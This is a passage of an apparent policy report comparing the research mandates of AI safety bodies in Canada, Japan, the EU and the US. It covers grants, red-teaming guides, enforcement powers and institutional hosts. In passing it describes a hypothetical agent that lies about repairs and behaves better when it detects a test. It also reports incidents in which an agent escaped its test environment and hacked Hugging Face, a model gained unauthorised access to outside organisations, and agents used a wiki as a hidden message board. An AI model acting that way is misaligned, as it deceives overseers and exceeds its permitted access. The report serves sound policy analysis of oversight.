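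Gillian Hadfield's alignment research project aims to use debate, a method the UK institute also studies, to assess and improve how AI agents reason about norms, meaning what people in a society regard as acceptable. Societies have developed institutions such as courts to settle disagreements about values. Hadfield is studying whether AI agents can learn to take part in such a system instead of following one fixed list of values.

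Other projects are closer to engineering. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safety systems for chemistry laboratories that AI runs with little human help. The systems include a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a group of AI agents that supervise the work, and a computer model of the laboratory (a "digital twin") for tracking conditions inside it. Mijung Park is looking for ways to remove troublesome training data, so that an image generator doesn't produce sexual content or reproduce private information it has memorised. Gauthier Gidel is building an automatic attacker that searches for weaknesses in language models. His work is closer to evaluation than the other projects are, though developers could also train their models against the attacks it finds.

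The two networks launched in November 2025 received C$700,000 each, seven times as much as each of the first projects, for twice as long. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks* that they are to design, develop and implement solutions. One deals with fake evidence reaching the courts. The other deals with linguistic minorities, whom AI models may serve badly because they handle some dialects worse than others. This second network works on a form of bias, a subject the UK institute had dropped nine months earlier.

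The March 2026 projects are further from computer science. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes a study by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of how chatbots affect voters. Earlier studies had found that a single conversation with a chatbot can change a person's beliefs. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative group of voters several times, comparing people who keep talking to the same chatbot with people who talk to it once. They also want to find out whether any difference arises because voters come to trust a familiar chatbot or because the chatbot becomes more persuasive by using what they said before.

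Michael Inzlicht's team will study chatbots that sound caring. Such a chatbot may comfort a patient but also win more trust than its medical advice deserves. The researchers will look for the features that cause misplaced trust and use signal detection theory to find where it leads to worse decisions. The theory gives separate measures of how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice at all. In a hypothetical case, patients accept 90% of a chatbot's good advice and 30% of its bad advice. If a warmer tone raises both figures, the patients may have become more trusting without getting better at judging the advice. Another team is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern the AI systems that affect them.

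Few of these subjects would fit the US centre's written functions. The range is broad, but a year's grant of C$100,000 can support up to two postdoctoral researchers and little computing. Under the October 2025 call, grant holders could spend at most 20% of a project's costs on computing power, or C$14,000 a year from the largest grant. Papernot told an audience in 2025 that the government's separate C$2 billion programme for computing was "really just keeping us afloat". Such grants are enough for a survey of voters, but a group that wants to retrain large models repeatedly would need computing power from somewhere else.

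For its first topics, the programme also prioritised present and emerging risks over the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival, but it soon included work on loss of control.

### Canada's part in the Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the UK institute's Alignment Project. This was about 3% of the C$29 million the project's backers had promised by then. Bengio joined the project's advisory board.

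In February 2026 CIFAR announced the four projects in the table. All of them are at Canadian universities, so Canada's contribution to an international fund supports its own researchers. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, writes that the projects also get specialised computing power and expert support, which probably helps them a lot because the other grants cover so little computing. The first year costs C$660,000. If the whole C$1 million is for these projects, the remaining C$340,000 would fund two of them for a second year at the same rate.

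Bei Jiang's project addresses behaviour so rare that ordinary tests miss it, a problem that also concerns the UK institute. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. One such tool is importance sampling, which means testing the riskiest situations more often than they occur and then adjusting the results to reflect their true frequency. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a model fails on one in 1,000 of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who picks requests at random would need about ten million of them to expect ten failures, while one who uses only hostile requests would need about 10,000 and could divide the resulting failure rate by 1,000 to get the overall one. The method requires knowing which requests are risky and how common they are, which nobody may know for a new model.

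Linglong Kong is studying whether developers can correct a model that has started to misbehave after release. Developers usually respond by training the model further on good examples. Kong wants to work out statistically how reliable this is when the bad behaviour resists correction, and whether developers need stronger safeguards. Zhijing Jin will use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn will generate artificial data from particle physics. The researchers know the exact rules that produced this data, so they can check whether a model has learned those rules or only imitates their results. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete set of rules to compare against.

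In this project, the Canadian institute pays for alignment research that its own office in the ministry would hardly be able to do. The British run the wider project and CIFAR runs the Canadian part, so the institute is two steps away from the research.

### What the government decided in 2026

In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million, as much as its original budget. The money is part of AI for All, Canada's new national AI strategy. In the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the money will go toward tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research, and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models. The strategy doesn't specify how many years the money will cover, or how much the ministry, CIFAR and the NRC will each get.

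The government publicised only one of these uses. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) presents the expansion as paying for transparent evaluations to help Canadians use AI safely, and does not mention research. A press release is a poor guide to a budget, and the strategy itself still includes research. But the emphasis fits a strategy whose main aims are economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%, and it regards public trust as a condition for that. Publishing a test of a popular model can build trust, or correct misplaced trust, within months, while a proof about several cooperating agents will take years to have that effect.

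Evaluation was also the subject of the institute's first blog post, in July 2026, and is a large part of the agreement that Canada and the UK renewed on 13 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the partnership as combining Canada's strength in AI research with British expertise in testing. The planned work consists largely of common security standards, information sharing (including secret information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance), and regular exchanges on frontier models and how to evaluate them. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

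An institute needs its own technical staff before it can exchange them. If the new money pays for evaluators at the ministry, the Canadian institute's testing will become more like the British institute's, while university researchers continue to do most of the work on remedies. The government has not announced this division of work, but it would follow from what it has published. Some of the work on standards is going to other bodies. The strategy renews funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme and creates a separate scheme to certify trustworthy AI products.

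### Japan's institute as a coordinator

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy and industry ministry that is best known for its cybersecurity work and its exams for computer engineers. The institute describes its role as supporting the government by surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and helping to prepare standards. As Japan's hub for AI safety, it also collects what companies and universities have learned, puts them in touch with each other, and works with institutes abroad.

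None of this requires Japan's institute to run a laboratory, and Araujo and colleagues reported that it was banned from doing research and development. A written ban was unusual, since even the US centre's mandate left some room for experiments on remedies. Under the ban, a Japanese official who wanted to start experiments on deceptive agents would first have to explain why they were not research and development.

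The exclusion makes more sense beside the rest of the Japanese state, which already had several places for such work. A liaison council of ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, agrees on the institute's main policies. Among its members are the ministries for industry, communications, science, foreign affairs and defence. National research institutes take part too:

- RIKEN, a large research organisation with a centre for artificial intelligence;
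- the National Institute of Informatics, which leads a project to build open Japanese language models;
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which has written guidelines on the quality of machine-learning systems;
- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, which works on language technology and cybersecurity.

These bodies have their own scientists and get their money through their own ministries. Researchers from RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics, for example, built AnswerCarefully, a collection of dangerous questions in Japanese with safe model answers. Developers can use the questions to test a language model, and the answers to train it to respond more safely. The second use is a form of mitigation. Japan got this research without its AI safety institute having to do it, but the institute could not have ordered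 the work.

A coordinating institute can still help keep ministries from paying for similar tests and make companies aware of public datasets they might otherwise never hear about. It can also tell researchers which problems companies face in practice. But its influence depends on the other organisations. If every ministry on the council agrees that deceptive agents matter but none wants to spend its own budget on them, the institute cannot fund the research itself, because it has no grant programme.

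### The Japanese guides

The institute's best-known products are two guides from September 2024, which it has since revised. One covers what to evaluate in an AI system, and the other covers red teaming, in which people attack a system as an opponent would to find its weaknesses. Both guides are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that develop or provide systems based on large language models.

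The evaluation guide sets out ten aspects of safety, including control of toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality. For each, it explains what an evaluator should look for and gives examples. The red-teaming guide describes an exercise from start to finish. An organisation first decides what it wants to protect, chooses a team and studies the system's structure. It then works out how an attacker might cause harm and tries the attacks. Finally, it reports the weaknesses and plans improvements.

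A firm that sells the lying repair agent could use the first guide to decide that its safety tests should cover false reports, and the second to organise a team that tries to provoke them. The team might discover that the agent lies mostly when a user is in a hurry. Under the guides, the firm would then make improvements and check them, but if the fix required a new training method, the guides could not supply it. Standards work in the US has the same limit.

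Writing a guide takes technical judgement because the institute has to decide which dangers to include and whether existing tests measure them. It has also taken part in the international network's joint testing. The institute is a coordinator with a modest mandate for measurement, and it is banned from research and development. Its staff might still try something new, and if they invent a test during this work, that counts as research.

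### What the 2025 law and the national plan changed

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its title refers to promoting AI research, development and use. The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required the government to draw up a national AI plan. It also requires the government to study AI that harms people's rights and advise companies on what to do, but sets no fines for companies that ignore the advice.

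The law made research a national aim, but it did not turn the safety institute into a research body or give it its own charter. The institute remained a government creation inside an existing agency. It mainly gained a clearer route to people with authority, since coordination is easier when the ministries on a council also answer to a headquarters under the prime minister that can tell them to cooperate.

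The cabinet adopted the plan, which included strengthening the institute, on 23 December 2025. The institute's work had consisted of guides and meetings, and it reportedly had around 30 staff. The government intended to double that number first and was considering an eventual staff of about 200, which it described as the British level.

More staff would not automatically mean a wider research mandate. Sixty people could write more guides, test more models and manage more partnerships without running any experiments on remedies. The limits would be harder to maintain with 200 people, because the government would have to recruit technical experts, and experts who test models tend to want to know why the models fail. Even so, the legal and written permission would have to change before the institute could compete with RIKEN for such a project, and RIKEN's ministry might object.

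### Whether writing the questions is enough

There is a good case that an institute has a research mandate even if it only writes the research questions and leaves others to answer them. Choosing a question is part of science, and it often determines whether the result is worth having. National science funders usually run no laboratories, but the research they fund is still considered part of their work. Jiang and Kong might have spent 2026 on something else if the Canadian institute had not made alignment a priority and contributed C$1 million.

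The argument for an institute employing its own researchers is that they can change plans after the first experiment. Suppose a professor with a one-year grant finds that the repair agent lies only when it detects signs of a test. The obvious next step is to disguise the tests, but the grant is for work on training methods and ends in March. An institute's own researchers could change the plan the same day. A funder has to approve the change or wait for its next call for proposals, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Developers may also refuse to give universities unreleased models, which leaves outside researchers with older or weaker ones. An institute that employs few scientists may struggle to recognise when the research it funds is wrong.

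Both arguments are partly right, but an institute's mandate depends on its resources as well as its permission. Money is one of those resources, since it can get a question studied that nobody would otherwise take up. An institute with neither money nor authority over people who have it can only ask others to study its questions.

By this test, Canada has given its institute a research mandate that includes alignment, although other organizations carry out the research. The mandate is strongest in the NRC's stream, where the government chooses the question and federal scientists have to answer it. It is weaker at CIFAR, where the institute names a field such as alignment and the researchers choose whether to study debate, rare failures or particle physics. The CIFAR arrangement would be little help to a minister who needed an answer about a particular model quickly, but it would let scientists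 pursue ideas that no minister had thought of.

The Japanese institute doesn't pass the test for mitigation or alignment research. It may identify the questions, and Japan may well answer them, but the ministries and their research institutes hold the permission and the money. Those ministries sit on the institute's council. If they regularly turned its questions into funded projects, the Japanese government as a whole could produce a result much like Canada's, though organized differently. The ministries would still decide each time, and the institute can't pay for a project if they decline.

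One institute can be on both sides of this distinction in different activities. In July 2025 the international network published a research agenda on synthetic content, led by Canada and Australia. The agenda is partly a way to tell scientists in ten jurisdictions what the institutes would like to know about deepfakes. The Canadian institute can only hope that someone in Japan or Kenya takes up the questions. At home it had included synthetic content among the priorities for CIFAR's grants, and four months later one of the two C$700,000 networks began work on fake evidence in Canadian courts.

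## Research in support of regulation: the EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only body in this comparison that can give companies orders. The European Commission created it in January 2024 to enforce the AI Act, and most of its scientific work serves that purpose. It is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal identity. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, according to *Article 92* in the online edition published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

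### The power to insist

Unlike the UK institute and the US centre, the AI Office doesn't have to wait for companies to offer it their models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists four powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it.
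- Under Article 93, it can order a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access. The AI Office investigates and helps prepare these decisions, in practice proposing the fines that the Commission imposes.

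The European Commission's *Article 92* matters most for research. It lets the office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the provider's documents have not settled the question. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can ask for access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by other technical means, including source code.

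Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules would also let the Commission demand a model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Alignment researchers would like this kind of access, but the Commission has to state the purpose of each request. If it obtained a model's weights to check a company's security, its scientists probably could not keep them to study how models learn to lie.

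### Research in the legal texts

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) has nine articles, and none of them contains the word "research". The word appears only in a footnote, as part of the full title of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Several provisions nevertheless deal with scientific work:

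| Provision | What it covers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, recitals 3 to 5 | Understanding what AI can do and what risks it poses, building expertise, and working with scientists | Reasons for creating the office |
| Decision, Article 3(1)(a) | Developing "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating general-purpose models | Research on measurement |
| Decision, Article 3(1)(c) | Watching for unforeseen risks | Monitoring |
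| Decision, Article 3(1)(d) | Investigating possible infringements, including by evaluating models | Evaluation |
| Decision, Article 3(2)(c) and (d) | Helping to prepare guidelines, standardised protocols and requests for new standards | Standards work |
| Decision, Article 5(2)(a) | Working with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on testing | Evaluation with another body |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Evaluating a model, with outside experts if necessary | Evaluation |

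Article 3(1)(a) gives the office its clearest permission to do research, since it lets the office invent tests, which counts as research here. The permission is quite broad. For example, if nobody knows how to measure whether a model would resist its developer's control, the office may try to develop a way.

The EU AI Office's research mandate covers only measurement, and the office has to use it for "implementing and enforcing" the AI Act. The UK government gave its institute a research function partly because it thought evaluations would never be enough. The Commission, by contrast, asked for the science it needed to enforce a law.

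The office also has looser tasks outside enforcement. It monitors AI markets and technologies, and supports faster development and use of trustworthy AI. An official who wanted to start a study of safer training methods could cite the second task, though the Commission clearly had economic growth in mind, because the same sentence mentions competitiveness and start-ups.

### Who does the science

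The office employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only one of its six units works on AI safety. The others deal with regulation, robotics, innovation policy, health, and socially beneficial uses of AI.

The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff a year earlier. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71 and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two during 2027. That would be an increase of more than half, but some of the new staff will work on compliance rather than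 testing.

The safety unit had no head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the office began operating. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has worked in digital policy for two decades, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty in May 2025, when Euronews (2025) quoted the job advertisement, which called for a particular focus on "the testing and evaluation of General-Purpose AI models". By August 2026 the post had gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* also lists AI innovation among his duties.

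The Commission also has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, which runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The centre began by examining the algorithms of large online platforms. Under the 2024 decision, the AI Office works with the centre to evaluate general-purpose models, so some of the office's science can come from professional researchers who don't handle cases against companies.

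Another source is the scientific panel, for which the Commission sought 60 independent experts in 2025. Its call for applicants asked for expertise to support the "implementation and enforcement" of the AI Act (European Commission, 2025). The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission says the panel will warn the office of systemic risks, advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and help the authorities that check AI products on the market.

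The office can use a formal alert from the panel as grounds for evaluating a model under Article 92. Suppose a panel member discovers, in her university laboratory, that a popular AI agent hides its failures whenever it detects a test. If the panel sends an alert, the office could open an evaluation and appoint panel members to do the testing. University scientists might then both discover the problem and confirm it, using the office's legal authority. In Canada, a researcher with the same finding could publish it, but could not trigger an official investigation that the company had to cooperate with.

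The Commission also buys evaluation work. In 2025 it invited bids for up to €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five lots covered specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The Commission was mainly buying better measurement of risks. The first round of the UK institute's Alignment Project, which was worth about three times as much, funded work on remedies.

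These contracts are large for an office whose initial budget CFG put at €46.5 million, all of it taken from existing budgets. Its officials came from elsewhere in the department, and its operating money came from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which mostly helps businesses and public services adopt digital technology.

### Enforcement questions and remedy questions

Suppose a company sells the lying repair agent in the EU, and the office wants to know whether the company has met its obligations. The office would need to find out how often the agent lies, whether it behaves better when it recognises a test, whether the company's risk assessment mentions the problem, and whether any fix the company claims to have made works. Some of this would require original research, because a test that the agent can't recognise may not exist yet. It would still be research for enforcement,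 because the office would use the findings to decide what to do about the company.

Research on remedies would examine how a developer should train an agent to admit failure even when nobody is monitoring it. The office can close its case without knowing this, because it can order the company to reduce the risk, and the company has to work out how.

The boundary is hard to draw when the office judges a remedy someone else proposed. If a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of false reports, the office's scientists have to understand monitors well enough to look for the reports it misses, and they may discover how to improve it. But they would be starting from the company's solution and would have no reason to continue once they knew whether it was good enough.

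This arrangement works well as long as somebody knows how to reduce the risk. If nobody does, an order to reduce it will achieve little, and the Commission may have to choose between leaving the model on the market and restricting or withdrawing it. The UK institute's directors admitted in their letter that alignment was still unsolved in November 2026, so the office could face this problem with the models that worry it most.

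### Alignment research and EU funding

The AI Office has no mandate for alignment research. The Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks the office has to deal with, but the office's tasks are to measure that risk and make companies reduce it. Unlike the Japanese institute, it hasn't been banned from experimenting with remedies, but a study of honest agents would need staff and money that the office has for other purposes.

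EU research funding only partly fills the gap. A university scientist can propose an alignment project to Horizon Europe or to the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers, and may well win a grant. But the proposal competes with others on different subjects, and the office can't count on anyone studying the remedy it needs. This arrangement is weaker than Canada's, where the institute names alignment as a priority and CIFAR looks for projects that fit.

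The large programmes that the Commission presents alongside the AI Office's work promote the use of AI. GenAI4EU develops new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector, and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages businesses, especially small ones, to adopt AI. The Commission does not list an alignment fund among these programmes, and no EU body is among the 15 partners in the Alignment Project.

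### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed this the next day. The date had been in some doubt because the EU was amending the Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Companies had been required to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for violations during the first year.

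The office used its new powers within a month. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions. His firm represents model providers, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

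Some of the questions were about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

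The answers could help the office's own research. The office can now compare the safety practices of competing companies, which a university researcher could do only if each company agreed. Companies must also report serious incidents without undue delay. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The office learns from such reports about dangerous behaviour that testers may not have thought to look for. But much of this material is confidential, so outside scientists may not be able to build on it.

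On 11 September, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen reports that another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 10 September and was testing both. ENISA's work shows that the EU can examine the newest models, but it doesn't show whether the AI Office's own unit is ready to do so.

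In October Virkkunen spoke about the office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, links the requests to two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

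Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and the outcome could affect research as well as fines. If the Act doesn't cover a model that misbehaves during a company's own tests, the office will have a weaker claim to study such behaviour before release, when a remedy would be most useful. So far the office has mainly asked for documents, and there is no public account of a formal evaluation under Article 92.

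### Whether a regulator should do open-ended research

In 2024, CFG argued that the AI Office should concentrate on enforcing the law and "leave the risk assessment and safety work to some new institution". One possibility was a "CERN for AI" (named after the European particle physics laboratory), which would put science before regulation.

CFG gave several reasons. A regulator may find it hard to win the trust of companies it might later punish. The office also has to promote innovation and AI use, which compete with safety for its attention. And it had been slow to hire scientists. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist, while the UK institute had published a progress report within 81 days and recruited well-known researchers.

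The first reason is strongest for open-ended research. A company might let a visiting scientist explore an unreleased model for months if the worst outcome were an embarrassing paper, but it would be more careful if her colleagues could fine it for what she found. Although the office can demand access, a company that does only what is required is unlikely to volunteer odd results that nobody knew to ask about.

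The hiring record looks worse now than when CFG wrote, because both posts stayed empty for well over a year. It's less clear that the mixture of jobs caused the delay. The Commission may be slow to recruit, in which case a new EU institution might have had the same trouble.

The counterargument is that a regulator needs good scientists to do its main job. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission should look outside its own staff for the office's lead scientific adviser. They wrote that without a well-qualified leader, the office would struggle to attract the scientific and technical talent it needs. CFG published this article too, so the think tank seems to have wanted the office to have a strong scientific team, even though it doubted that the office should be the EU's safety institute.

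*AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, points to an advantage of combining research with regulation: the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models that institutes elsewhere often lack. Moving all the research to a separate laboratory could leave the scientists without guaranteed access, unless the Commission appointed them as independent experts.

The requests of August 2026 support the reply as far as measurement is concerned. A company can describe its safeguards over hundreds of pages, and an official who has never tried to break one will have trouble finding the weak point. Safeguards researchers are more likely to find it, but they may not want a job that consists only of reading such documents. This is a reason for the office to employ researchers and give them some freedom, but it doesn't show that the office itself has to discover how to align a model,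 as long as somebody else is working on it.

### Sharing the work with the UK institute

The UK institute is an obvious candidate for that role. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers how the institute and the AI Office could cooperate. When the brief appeared in March 2025, the institute had evaluated 16 models. The AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, but it had consulted more than 1,000 participants on a code of practice for companies.

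The brief describes four levels of cooperation. In collaboration, the two bodies solve a problem together, for example by developing standards or testing models after release. In coordination, each adapts its work to the other's, perhaps by agreeing who will evaluate which models. In communication, they share information, such as incident reports, without expecting each other to act on it. At the fourth level, they would work separately on anything too sensitive to share.

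Research on evaluation would come under coordination. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the UK institute lead on new evaluation methods, the abilities of frontier models and open-source testing software. The AI Office would study how to standardise evaluations, build them into regulation and support independent organisations that develop tests. For instance, the UK institute might invent a test for hidden dishonesty, and the office would turn it into a procedure that gives the same result in every laboratory and can be defended in a legal dispute.

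This would save the office from repeating work the British had already done well, notably on chemical and biological risks. It would also make the office partly dependent on an institute that answers to another government. When the UK institute lost access to new models in September 2026, a European regulator relying on its results would have had to wait too. The paper warns that specialisation works badly if the tools one side develops are useful only in its own country or reflect its political priorities.

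Companies might also give the UK institute less access if they expected its findings to reach a body that can fine them. The brief mentions this difference between the two institutions and recommends separate work where tests involve proprietary information. The institute could still share its methods, which reveal little about any one company.

The brief proposes joint research on evaluation, ways of verifying claims about AI systems, and methods that protect privacy, but not on alignment. If the AI Office needed a remedy that no company had found, it could consult the UK institute's published work, but under this plan it would have no say in which remedies the institute studied.

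## Explaining the choices by host body, money and hiring

The AI Office does research for enforcement largely because its host, the Commission, enforces the AI Act. The host body might explain the American and British mandates in the same way. The argument runs as follows:

1. A new institute takes on the habits and legal duties of its host body.
2. NIST, the host of the US centre, exists to measure things and develop standards.
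3. The UK institute began as a taskforce with the prime minister's direct backing.
4. Therefore the US centre received a mandate for standards and evaluation, and the UK institute received a broad one.

### What an institute takes from its host

Of the two claims in the opening premise, the one about legal duties is easier to support. No law establishes the US centre, but the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST, which houses it, to support measurement research and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. This law would clearly cover developing a test for the agent that lies about its repairs. It would less clearly cover developing a new way to train the agent, though a lawyer could perhaps present that as preparation for a standard.

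Congress was less strict when it provided the money. The wording for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, gives the centre up to $10 million "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", a phrase that does not limit the research to measurement.

Officials have also cited the host body as a reason for a narrow mandate. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre should "focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. But Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* shows that in the same answer he credited the administration with turning a safety institute into one for standards and innovation, a change made seven months earlier. His answer shows that he used the host to justify the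 choice, but it is weaker evidence that the host caused it.

A host body's habits are harder to trace than laws. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director and "acts as a startup within government". CFG used almost the same phrase for the UK institute in 2024. A recruiting slogan is weak evidence, but it suggests that managers in both countries expected the host's habits to hinder them and wanted to keep those habits out.

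The UK institute fits poorly with the premise that institutes copy their hosts. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that had hardly any frontier AI researchers when the taskforce began. An institute that copied this host would have written policy papers. In the argument, the US host is the agency on the organisation chart but the UK host is the politician behind the project, and this change of definition avoids the problem.

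Neither the host body nor political backing correctly predicts the breadth of the research mandate in both countries. The American institute was placed in an agency with more than 2,000 research staff and the British one in a ministry, which would suggest a broader mandate for the American institute. The American institute began with a president's executive order and the British one with a prime minister's taskforce, which would suggest broad mandates for both.

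### What NIST does besides measurement

NIST does a lot of laboratory science that goes beyond measuring and setting standards. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $90 million in 2026 for quantum science, $53 million for a neutron research centre, and $51 million for research on fire and on how well buildings withstand disasters. The fire researchers burn full-size rooms to learn how fires spread. They also look for ways to slow fires, which would be mitigation research if the hazard were an AI model.

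Measurement is still the largest part of NIST's work. Core measurement accounts for 1,113 of the 2,281 full-time equivalents in its main research account. When NIST's scientists find a remedy, it often reaches the public through a standard or building code that others adopt. The premise is therefore right about NIST's main purpose, but it doesn't show that NIST couldn't host research on safer AI.

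The argument is stronger if it rests on how NIST divides its AI work. Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026, including $10 million for the centre, as House members noted in ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) split its AI programmes between the centre and the older Information Technology Laboratory. A host that already has an AI laboratory can give a new centre a narrower job. But this doesn't explain why the centre's functions left out alignment research, since NIST had not made that the laboratory's speciality either.

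### What the prime minister's backing explains

The British institute did have the prime minister's backing, and that backing has outlasted the prime minister who first gave it. The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were growing faster than even they had expected. Under his successor, Keir Starmer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026, Andy Burnham and the Cabinet Office jointly announced Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Two months later, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham directly.

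A prime minister's backing can get an institute money quickly and persuade companies to give it access. It is less clear why it would lead to research on remedies. An institute that only ran tests would have met the concern about companies assessing their own safety. Somebody in government also had to believe that tests were not enough, and a prime minister could have backed founders who thought tests were sufficient.

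The US centre is a small test of the same idea. Its officials began reporting informally to a White House office in autumn 2026, but its six functions did not change. France is another test, because the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps lead its institute, which concentrates on evaluation and security.

### A new mandate under the same host

The centre's own history is the strongest objection to explaining these choices by host body. NIST hosted it both before and after the Commerce Department narrowed the centre's research functions in June 2025, so the host body can't explain that change.

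A defender of the host-body explanation could reply that the host limited how far the mandate could change. All three of the department's texts made measurement central, and none listed alignment research. MeriTalk reports that Obernolte saw "many of the same functions" under both administrations. On this view, NIST made measurement the default, and politicians chose which dangers to measure.

Even this weaker claim has exceptions. NIST's March 2026 presentation listed promoting AI adoption across the American economy and tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas. Neither is a natural job for a measurement agency, and both match the administration's AI Action Plan. If political leaders could add these, they could also have added research on remedies. The House Science Committee did something similar when it put interpretability research into its bill and left the centre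 inside NIST.

Some lawmakers nevertheless think the host matters. The House bill calls for a study of moving the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, members have also discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as hosts, partly because Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so an institute there might find it easier to train models for alignment experiments. However, the lawmakers seem more interested in authority and independence than in a wider research mandate.

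### Four more hosts

Singapore, South Korea, France and India allow a broader test because each used a different kind of host.

| Country | Host | Written research function | Example of output | Does the host predict the function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
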